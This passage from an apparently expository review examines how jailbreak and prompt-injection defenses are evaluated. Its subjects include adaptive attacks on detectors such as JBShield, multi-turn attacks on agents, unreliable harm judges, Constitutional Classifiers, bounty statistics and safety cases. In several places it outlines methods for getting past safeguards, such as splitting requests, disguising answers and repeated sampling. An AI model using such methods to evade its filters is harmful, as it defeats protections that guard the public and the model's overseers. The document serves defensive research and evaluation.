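Nasr and colleagues concede that filters can still be useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. On one task in the competition, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON, or about 1 in 9 compared with 1 in 250. But on another task, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, PromptGuard seemed to make things worse, and the share of successful submissions rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Each comparison covers a single task and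 mixes experts with beginners, so neither reliably measures how much a defense slows attackers down.

### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

JBShield uses a model's internal state to compute two scores, one for how harmful the request seems and one for how much it resembles a known kind of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high. Its designers reported a 0% success rate for GCG-style attacks on Llama 3 8B, including an adaptive one. Derya and Sunar note that the designers did not describe the adaptive attack in detail or release code for it.

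The rule gives an attacker an easy way out, because lowering either score is enough. Derya and Sunar tried three versions of GCG on 100 harmful requests. They report success as a share of the requests for which the attack produced a finished candidate, so the last column converts their figures to a share of all 100:

| What the attack aimed to do | Finished candidates | Success among those | Success out of 100 |
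|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Lower the harmfulness score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The paper presents the combined attack as the strongest, but it broke no more requests than the one that only lowered the harmfulness score. Both attacks succeeded far more often than the 0% figure implied. JBShield can also adjust the model's internal state when it detects something suspicious, and with this addition the combined attack succeeded 30.7% of the time. Without the adjustment, recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples still left attack success rates between 43.6% and 64.1%.

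Derya and Sunar built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how far the model's internal state leans towards refusal at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers f(x) for a prompt x. Ordinary harmless prompts form one cluster of such numbers, and plainly harmful prompts, which the model refuses anyway, form another. RTV computes the distance to each cluster, adjusted for the cluster's mean μ and spread Σ, and flags a prompt that is far from both:

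$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)}, \qquad \text{flag if } \min(d_{\text{harmless}},\, d_{\text{harmful}}) > T$$

With the threshold T set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that had evaded JBShield's detector. It was weaker against fluent jailbreaks written by a language model, catching 58% of those from PAIR, while JBShield caught 77%.

They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. This is better practice than most designers follow, but the 7% is weak evidence because most runs were cut off at the 600-step limit and all used the same model.

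The attack may also have contained a mistake. One term in its loss should pull a prompt towards the harmless cluster, where RTV would let it through. The paper prints this term as λ/(d² + ε), where d is the distance to that cluster, λ sets the term's weight and ε is a tiny constant. This shrinks as d grows, so minimising it pushes the prompt away from the cluster. It may only be a misprint, but if the attack ran as printed, the term pushed prompts in the wrong direction, which would fit with the smallest λ tested giving the best results.

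### One turn against fifteen

A test can also underestimate attackers by giving them only one try. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, introduces a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent and changes tactics based on the agent's responses. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first turn counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

Adaptation may not explain the whole increase. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker gets a fresh chance in each one. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing would still succeed at least once in 15 rounds 14% of the time. The cause matters little to someone deploying an agent, because real attackers can also try again.

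The benchmark gives little support for a single robustness ranking. Attacks succeeded at similar rates overall against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Those two scenario rates probably come from about 15 attempts each, but the gap is still too large to be chance. The choice of attacker also mattered, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

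### Judges that count too many successes

Unreliable judges are mainly a problem for jailbreaks. In AgentDojo, a program can usually check whether the agent carried out the planted task.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful. By its counts, the labellers agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The text gives 78% as the harmful share, but that seems to be a slip.) They counted even a wrong or useless answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply. The paper also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and found them little better than guessing.

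The title somewhat overstates the result. One judge had already counted every answer in the study as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the set left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. In an ordinary evaluation, where most answers are refusals, the same judges would be much more accurate overall.

But attacks that make many attempts select for these hard cases. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If an evaluator collects 512 harmless answers to a request and counts one flag as a success, the attack appears to succeed 99.4% of the time. On one model in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that the judge scored highest relied on this kind of mass sampling. It fell to last place once the researchers multiplied each attack's score by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful.

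The 213% overcount in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* comes from a small sample of 60 requests, used in one attack on the circuit-breaker model. The judge counted 22 successes (36.7%), while human labels gave 7 (11.7%). One researcher labelled all 65 flagged answers without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. Circuit breakers may be especially prone to this error because some judges mistake the nonsense these models produce for harmful content.

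A judge's errors can also create differences between models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first scored answers by looking for refusal phrases. Attacks seemed to succeed 16.8% of the time on Llama 3 and 40.8% on Llama 3.1. When a language model judged the same answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed at least 49 refusals in which Llama 3.1 used curly ones.

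The same paper, from November 2026, shows that fixed tests remain in use. It reports that a reminder to refuse harmful requests cut attack success on one model from 50% to 10%, but the test used 20 fixed prompts and the faulty phrase list. The researchers call the result provisional.

Better judges will help only if researchers also agree on what counts as a successful attack. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list seven jailbreak papers whose criteria range from the absence of refusal phrases to a breach of OpenAI's usage policy. They propose counting only complete, on-topic answers, and built a judge that removes irrelevant text before deciding. It agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult cases. Because they wrote both the definition and the labels, this figure shows only that the judge applies their criterion well. Other researchers may not accept that criterion.

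Attackers that learn from a score can also exploit flaws in how it is calculated. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, where the goal was to make the model output a particular phrase, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times. This raised the attacker's score without providing any evidence about the defense.

### Attempts at a standard automated test

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* proposes Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) as a jailbreak counterpart to AutoAttack. An attacker model writes many short texts for each harmful request, and a judge scores the target model's answers. The attacker then trains on pairs of its own texts to prefer the one whose answer scored higher, and the cycle repeats.

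The table gives success rates on 60 requests for three versions of Llama 3 8B, with 512 answers per request:

| Attack | No added defense | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53% | 0% | 10% |
| Best of seven earlier attacks | 73% | 32% | 22% |
| IHO | 73% | 62% | 55% |

Circuit breakers appear completely effective when tested with GCG alone, but under IHO they lower the attack success rate by 11 points. Even IHO probably misses many successful attacks, since Nasr and colleagues' attacker reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers, though on different requests and with a different scoring rule.

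The scores also depend heavily on the judge, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table counts answers rated above 0.8 as successes. With a cutoff of 0.5, IHO succeeds on every request against all three models, so the differences between them disappear. IHO also trains on this judge's ratings, so it may learn to raise them without getting more harmful answers. On 40 other requests, training raised the attack's success rate against circuit breakers from 25% to 72% under this judge, but only from 50% to 60% under HarmBench's. Against latent adversarial training, the gains under the two judges were much closer, at 22 and 20 points.

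Testing commercial models is also difficult. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, although they had a grant for this kind of research.

Other groups are working on similar tests. *Red-TTT* (2026) presents a jailbreak attack that keeps training while it runs, intended for developers to test models with before release. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses AI agents to improve prompt injections. On the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, an existing automated attack succeeded in 2, and the new one succeeded in 6 with a budget of 25 queries. The paper also finds that defenders resist less as the attacking model gets stronger. A robustness score therefore goes out of date as attackers improve, even if the defense stays the same. This is much less of a problem with PGD on images.

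### Defenses that have held so far

A few defenses did well against adaptive attacks in 2026, mostly in their designers' own tests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that, like RTV, reads the model's internal states. Three versions of GCG designed to evade it succeeded at most 19% of the time, whereas adaptive attacks on earlier detectors succeeded 74% of the time on average. JBShield's designers had also reported that it withstood an adaptive version of GCG, so this detector needs an independent test.

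The clearest result is for a narrower problem, protecting secrets in a model's instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that held used an ordinary program to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This check is easy because the developer can specify exactly which secrets to look for, but no such list exists for harmful advice or for every action an agent should not take.

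Nasr and colleagues left out another promising group, plan-then-execute defenses, of which CaMeL is the best-known example. These systems decide which tools to use from the user's request alone, before reading any outside material. Planted text arrives too late to add a step to the plan, so the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers, several of whom helped build CaMeL, say that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. For instance, an agent that must read an email to find out what to do next cannot plan every step in advance.

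The protection is also incomplete because outside text can still influence the details of a planned step. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out how to test CaMeL and similar systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the system's rules, optimises against the deployed version, and may try to disguise where text came from or persuade the user to approve an action. The paper argues that attack success rates near zero would be real evidence of progress, while failure of the defenses would mean the field had repeated its earlier mistake.

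## What a claim about a jailbreak defense should have to show

Most of the defenses in the 2025 re-tests failed against informed attackers who had plenty of time, but researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some think a defense should withstand such attackers before anyone calls it robust. Others expect every defense to fail eventually and want to know how much effort an attacker needs to break it. Still others would design the whole system so that a compromised model can do little harm.

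### Three standards of proof

Nasr and colleagues set the strictest standard. They say a defense should withstand an attacker who knows how it works and has ample computing power. They would accept a defense that relies on the attacker running out of computing power only if breaking it takes more than current technology can deliver, so one that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not qualify.

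The best argument for this standard is that defenders don't control attackers' budgets. Computing gets cheaper, attacking models improve, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can post it for others to use at no cost. A defense that stops only attackers with small budgets may therefore not work for long.

This standard is little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because probably no current chatbot meets it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. But its testers once needed only a few minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that works on most or all harmful requests about a subject), and now they need longer.

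Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could argue from the attacker's effort instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs works like this:

1. Experts on the danger in question write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered and how many hours it takes.
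3. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately. For example, red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test but lose time whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.
4. An "uplift model" combines the result with estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to cause harm in that time.

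In its simplest form, the last step is a sum over the time t that people are willing to spend:

$$\text{expected successes} = \sum_t n(t)\, p(t)$$

Here n(t) is the number of people who would spend time t, and p(t) is the chance that one of them succeeds. Suppose that 100 people a year try to cause some large-scale harm. Ninety of them give up after a month and ten after six months:

| | Chance of success in one month | Chance in six months | Expected successes a year |
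|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.2% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.40 |
| Safeguards that take a month to evade | 0.2% | 4% | 0.58 |

In this hypothetical example, the assistant adds 1.02 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.20 with them. Anyone with a free month can break the defense, but it still removes four-fifths of the added risk.

The calculation assumes that every attacker must find their own jailbreak. If the first one to succeed posts it online, the delay disappears for everyone, and the total goes back to 1.40 until the developer fixes the problem. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps looking for jailbreaks after release, pays people who report them, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. It retrains the model and its filters on known jailbreaks every 24 hours, and restricts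 access to the assistant if the forecast risk gets too close to a set limit.

System designers can avoid some of this estimation by limiting what the model can do. If an agent has no permission to send email, planted text cannot make it send any, even if the text takes over the model completely. Plan-then-execute systems such as CaMeL apply this idea to tool use, and a program that checks answers for known secrets applies it to leaks. The developer then has to test a fixed rule in ordinary software, which is much easier than predicting how a model will respond to every possible text.

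This approach works best against prompt injection. When a user asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, the answer itself is harmful, and the remaining options are cruder. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two of them: arguing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and making society more resilient, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

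### What the positions disagree about

People who hold these positions mostly agree that a determined attacker can get a current model to misbehave. One disagreement is over whether a defender can estimate and limit the attacker's effort. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see failed attempts, ban accounts and repair weaknesses. It can do none of this once people can download the weights and practise on their own copy. Claims about the attacker's effort are therefore much stronger for hosted models, while it is more realistic to assume that the attacker has ample computation when the model is downloadable.

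They also disagree about how much one success matters. If a jailbreak helps someone write spam, halving the success rate removes about half of the harm. If a single success could help someone kill thousands of people, the average success rate is of little use, and a developer needs to know how soon the first success is likely to come.

The cost-based argument also needs numbers that nobody can measure well, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues take some of these numbers from expert surveys. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, supports red-teaming but concedes that relating the results of red-teaming to overall risk needs more research. Nasr and colleagues avoid this problem because they make no claim about total risk.

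But both groups need much of the same evidence, a curve of attack success against effort by attackers who know the defense. Those who assume ample computation look at how high the curve eventually rises, while those who argue from the effort an attack requires compare the curve with how much effort real attackers are likely to make. The Google DeepMind plan gives its red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defense or looser filter settings, because real attackers might try much harder. It also keeps the red team separate from the designers so that they do not share blind spots.

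### What 300 blocked attacks show

Many published claims rest on much less than such a curve. Suppose that a filter blocks all 300 attacks in a fixed list. If each attack independently had a chance p of getting through, the filter would block all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.99\%$$

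A perfect score is therefore compatible with an attack success rate of about 1% per attempt. A filter that lets through 0.5% of attacks would get a perfect score 22% of the time. Against 1,000 independent attempts, the same filter would fail about five times on average and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once, by the same formula as for restarts.

The developer would need about 58,400 independent attacks, all of them failing, to support a claim that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing even one success. Few fixed lists of attacks are close to that long.

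Even the 1% figure depends on the 300 attacks being independent. If the list consists of ten jailbreak templates with 30 harmful requests each, and the filter works by recognising templates, there are effectively only ten independent tests and the upper bound is 26%. If the developer trained or tuned the filter on the same list, the calculation does not apply.

The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those on the list. If an attacker reads about the filter and designs a new attack, the 300 blocked attacks put no statistical limit on how often it will work. A larger list of old attacks would make the estimate more precise but would not solve this problem.

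Repeated attempts are not fully independent in practice. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured how often models complied with 100 harmful requests in plain language, without any jailbreak. They counted a request as successful if any attempt worked:

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 5% |
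| 36 | 94% | 63% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 9% |

Simply asking again raised the success rate on Vicuna, an older open model, by 40 percentage points, though some of the increase may come from the judge's false alarms, which also build up over many attempts. On GPT-3.5, the success rate was 46% after five attempts and 67% after 80. If every request had the same chance of success on every attempt, the rate after 80 would have been nearly 100%, but some requests succeed easily while others almost never do. The formula shows why the number of attempts matters, but an evaluator still has to measure how the success rate changes as attempts increase.

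### Constitutional Classifiers

The same arithmetic applies to the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which are some of the most extensive published for a deployed jailbreak defense. These classifiers are filters that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains on synthetic conversations it generates from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. They concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

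Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first test, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They could use any method, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In a later public challenge, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 for passing all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

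Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing costs by 23.7%. Further testing showed that attackers could get past them by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer would miss the meaning.

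Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a filter that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious conversations on to the full filter. In the final system, which adds only about 1% to the total computation, the first stage is a harmfulness probe that reuses internal states Claude already computes.

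They paid people to attack each version with eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column below gives 95% intervals calculated from their counts, on the generous assumption that queries are independent:

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
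|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The tests are good evidence that the filters make jailbreaking hard, since testers spent 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. They are much weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break than the earlier ones, because all four intervals overlap. If the final system were no better than the previous generation, testers would still have found at most one serious vulnerability about 15% of the time.

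The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Testers sent 198,000 queries in 1,700 hours, or about two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. Many beginners sending hopeless queries would lower the rate without making the defense any stronger. The prize rules and questions also changed between versions, which could affect who took part and how hard they tried.

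Average discovery times leave out the testers who gave up. Four attacks on the previous generation answered all eight questions, and the testers estimated that finding one took 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the whole-exchange filter took 100 hours. Suppose that 100 people try to find an attack, two succeed after ten hours, and the rest give up after 20. The average time to success is ten hours, but the group spent 990 hours per success. A curve showing the share of all testers who had succeeded by each hour would include those who gave up.

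No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. It is probably the most useful fact in the paper for someone worried about well-resourced attackers, because it shows that the bounty alone missed working attacks. Anthropic reported in its announcement that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system.

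A successful jailbreak may still make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. This supports measuring how useful the answers are as well as whether the model refused. But the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces the model's abilities less.

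### Nine things to report

The failures of both image and language defenses suggest nine things that a claim should include. Each would have exposed, or at least limited, a mistake that researchers have already made:

| What to report | A failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| The threat model and the harm | Cygnet stopped every automated attack in its designers' tests, but people with several turns broke it 70.4% of the time |
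| An adaptive attack by people who know how the defense works | PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed template but only 29% of adaptive ones |
| Success against attempts, time and cost | Attacks on agents that succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first turn succeeded up to 19% of the time over 15 rounds |
| Equal attack and tuning effort for baselines | Tuning one setting for only one method reversed the ranking of minimax training and TRADES |
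| A validated judge | A list of refusal phrases missed curly apostrophes and more than doubled the apparent success rate on Llama 3.1 |
| False refusals and lost usefulness | PIGuard roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that a Gemini agent completed |
| Confidence intervals | One vulnerability in 198,000 queries looks like a clear improvement on 13 in 695,000 |
| Access for outside testers | JBShield's designers reported 0% success for an adaptive attack they did not fully describe, and outsiders then succeeded on 47 of 100 requests |
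| New tests after changes | Constitutional Classifiers did well in early tests, but later testers found two new kinds of attack |

A claim without these items may still be true, but readers couldn't tell whether the defense or the evaluation produced the score.

### Defining the harm and counting attempts

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute asks developers to begin by turning a policy into a requirement. A policy that "users are not allowed" to carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so, stated with the attackers considered and any assumptions. Clymer and colleagues more specifically define the attacker as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. This detail makes the claim something a red team can test, which a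 general claim that a model is "safe" is not.

Some definitions of a successful attack are too broad to be useful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that if any harmful output counts, a user can succeed by pasting in harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. They suggest that researchers state whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. An ill-defined attack can be worth publishing if it shows an immediate danger, but for scientific questions they prefer narrow problems with exact limits, like the perturbation budgets used for images.

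Researchers also count successes in different ways. Luo and Han distinguish the average success rate over all attempts, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts works, and the share for which at least one of several versions of an attack works. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success on every request, the average success rate is 10%, but the rate for at least one success in 50 attempts is 99.5%. Both figures are correct, but it would be meaningless to compare one defense's average rate with another's rate over 50 attempts.

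Luo and Han fix the number of queries for each group of similar attacks, so an attack with more versions gets fewer repeats of each. This makes the attacks comparable, but it shows how a defense performs at only one query budget. A defense could look excellent at 15 queries and useless at 80. Evaluators should report results at several query budgets, along with the working hours and money spent, because a thousand automated queries may cost less than an hour of an expert's time.

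### Comparing defenses fairly

Evaluators should attack a new defense's rivals, including the undefended model, with as much effort as they attack the defense itself. They should also give simple alternatives fair settings. For a new filter, an obvious alternative is an old filter with a stricter threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues handled part of this well by adjusting the first two systems in their table to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the newer filter could not score better simply by refusing more. They also reported vulnerabilities per query because the amount of red-teaming was unequal. But that correction works only if doubling the queries about doubles the vulnerabilities found, which is doubtful when testers learn as they go or run out of ideas.

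The way researchers express an improvement can also mislead. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose a set of measures called Security Cube, which scores a defense by the relative reduction in attack success:

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

Here α is the attack success rate without the defense and α_d is the rate with it. A fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% both give ν = 0.5, although the remaining risk differs by a factor of 40. Papers should always report α and α_d next to ν.

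### Checking the judge and the cost to users

Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case of a judge favouring a defense, in which a developer could put the evaluation's judge inside the defense and block every answer it labels harmful. The defense would then get a perfect score by definition, even if it let through harmful answers that the judge misses. A filter trained on data similar to the judge's has a milder version of the same advantage. An evaluation therefore needs a judge independent of the defense, and people who check a sample of the judge's decisions without knowing which defense produced the answers.

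The sample should include answers that the judge called harmless. Security Cube compares the success rate measured by a judge with the rate measured by people, but the judge's errors can cancel out. If the judge wrongly flags ten harmless answers and misses ten harmful ones, the two rates are the same. Security Cube also measures agreement on individual answers, which reveals such mistakes.

Developers can make judging easier by saying what a harmful answer would contain. The judge in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checks whether each answer covers enough of a list of expected topics. It also considers technical detail and concrete steps. A vague or garbled answer is less likely to count as harmful than it would be under a judge that looks only for refusals. Setting the cutoff still takes judgment, since two answers that each contain a different half of a procedure might both fall below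 it but be dangerous together.

A claim about a jailbreak defense should give equal attention to how often the defense refuses harmless queries. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the final Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

A filter could refuse many legitimate questions from biologists and still have a very low overall refusal rate, because most people never ask a chatbot about toxins. Developers should therefore report a separate refusal rate for harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. Luo and Han give ordinary instructions to the defended model and a reference model, and measure usefulness by how often a judge prefers the defended model's answers. This can detect a general loss of quality but may miss refusals in a specialised field.

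### Uncertainty that matches the claim

A confidence interval is useful only if it describes the right kind of variation. Security Cube includes a measure of "attack stability", meant to show how consistently an attack works when repeated, but calculates it as the standard deviation of success rates across harmful requests. An attack that always works on half the requests and never on the others gets the worst possible score, 0.5, even though repeating it never changes the result. The measure gives a perfect score of zero to an attack that works half the time on every request, so its result varies from one attempt to the next.

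The measure describes how results differ between requests, so it doesn't show how much they would vary if the attack were repeated. Estimating that variation requires running the whole attack several times. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new harmful requests should resample the requests, and one who wants to generalise to new attackers should resample the people. For a bounty with two successful participants, the interval from resampling people will be very wide, however many queries they sent.

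Xu and colleagues also compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 evaluated attacks only by success rate. Reporting more metrics would help, but only if each one measures what its name suggests.

### Outside testers, prices and repairs

Nasr and colleagues recommend that academic researchers try to break their own defense by hand, then release the code and an easy way for others to attack it. They want companies to give human testers the details of every defense in the system. Outside access let researchers correct many claims about image defenses and a few mistaken attacks.

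Bounties give companies many more testers and can continue after release. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* aims to test both whether the company's filters stop jailbreaks and whether its monitoring notices them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have called such programs potentially useful. Independent contests can cover several companies at once. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading developers.

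A prize also helps to estimate roughly what a jailbreak costs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, less than the $30,000 limit for a novice in the safety case. If many skilled people try and nobody claims the money, finding a jailbreak probably costs more than the prize for most of them. An unclaimed prize shows very little if few people try, and some people may prefer to keep a jailbreak or sell it elsewhere. Companies should therefore publish the number of participants, their hours and the rules along with the number of winners.

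A bounty's rules determine which attacks it can find. If a program pays only for universal jailbreaks about weapons, nobody has a reason to report a method that gets the model to answer a single dangerous question, or one that works on a different subject. A lack of winning entries is therefore no evidence of whether the defense stops those attacks.

A result also applies only to the version tested. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update hosted models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be attacking a different system. An evaluation should give the model version, the filter settings and the date. After a developer patches a weakness, replaying the old jailbreak shows only whether the patch blocks that jailbreak. A changed defense should be tested with a new adaptive attack, as Athalye and colleagues argued for image defenses.

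### Where current practice falls short

No single approach covers all nine items. This table compares two academic frameworks, the UK-backed safety case and the published tests of a commercial defense:

| | Xu and colleagues | Luo and Han | Clymer and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and harm | Attacker's access; harm as a policy violation | Single-turn, black-box; 100 fixed requests | Novices, one route to large-scale harm | Universal jailbreaks about weapons |
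| Informed adaptive attack | 13 existing attacks | 19 existing attacks | Skilled red team, any input | Paid testers, any method |
| Effort | Tokens and time | One query limit per group | Curve of requests against hours | Total queries, some hours |
| Equal baselines | Not a listed measure | Equal query limits | Assistant without safeguards | Unequal red-teaming |
| Judge | Agreement with people | Existing judge | Grades from 0 to 1 | Topic list for each question |
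| Usefulness | Score on ordinary tasks | Score on ordinary instructions | Not part of the claim | Refusals in real traffic |
| Uncertainty | Spread across requests | No intervals in the main comparison | Cautious estimates of risk | No intervals with the main rates |
| Outside testers | Released code | Released code | Possible bounty | Bounty |
| New tests | Recommends continuous red-teaming | Some newer models | Throughout deployment | Several versions; continuing bounty |

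The academic frameworks are best at repeatable measurement and worst at testing attacks designed for a particular defense. Luo and Han, for instance, choose five representative attacks before they test any defense. This is fair to the defenses, but an attacker would not work that way. The company tests and the safety case rely on people who can adapt their attacks, but outsiders cannot easily repeat that work.

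The AI Security Institute's guidance falls between the two. Its five steps are to state the requirement, list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. It recommends involving third parties and sharing the final justification with them. But developers can offer several kinds of evidence, including tests on existing datasets. The five steps themselves set no minimum attack budget or statistical standard, so a developer could follow them with a very strong evaluation or a fairly weak one.

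Legal requirements are even less specific. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, but the relevant article does not specify how long testers must try or what they must know about the defense. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Unless these companies use the same attack budgets and definitions of success, nobody can tell from their test results whose safeguards are harder to break.
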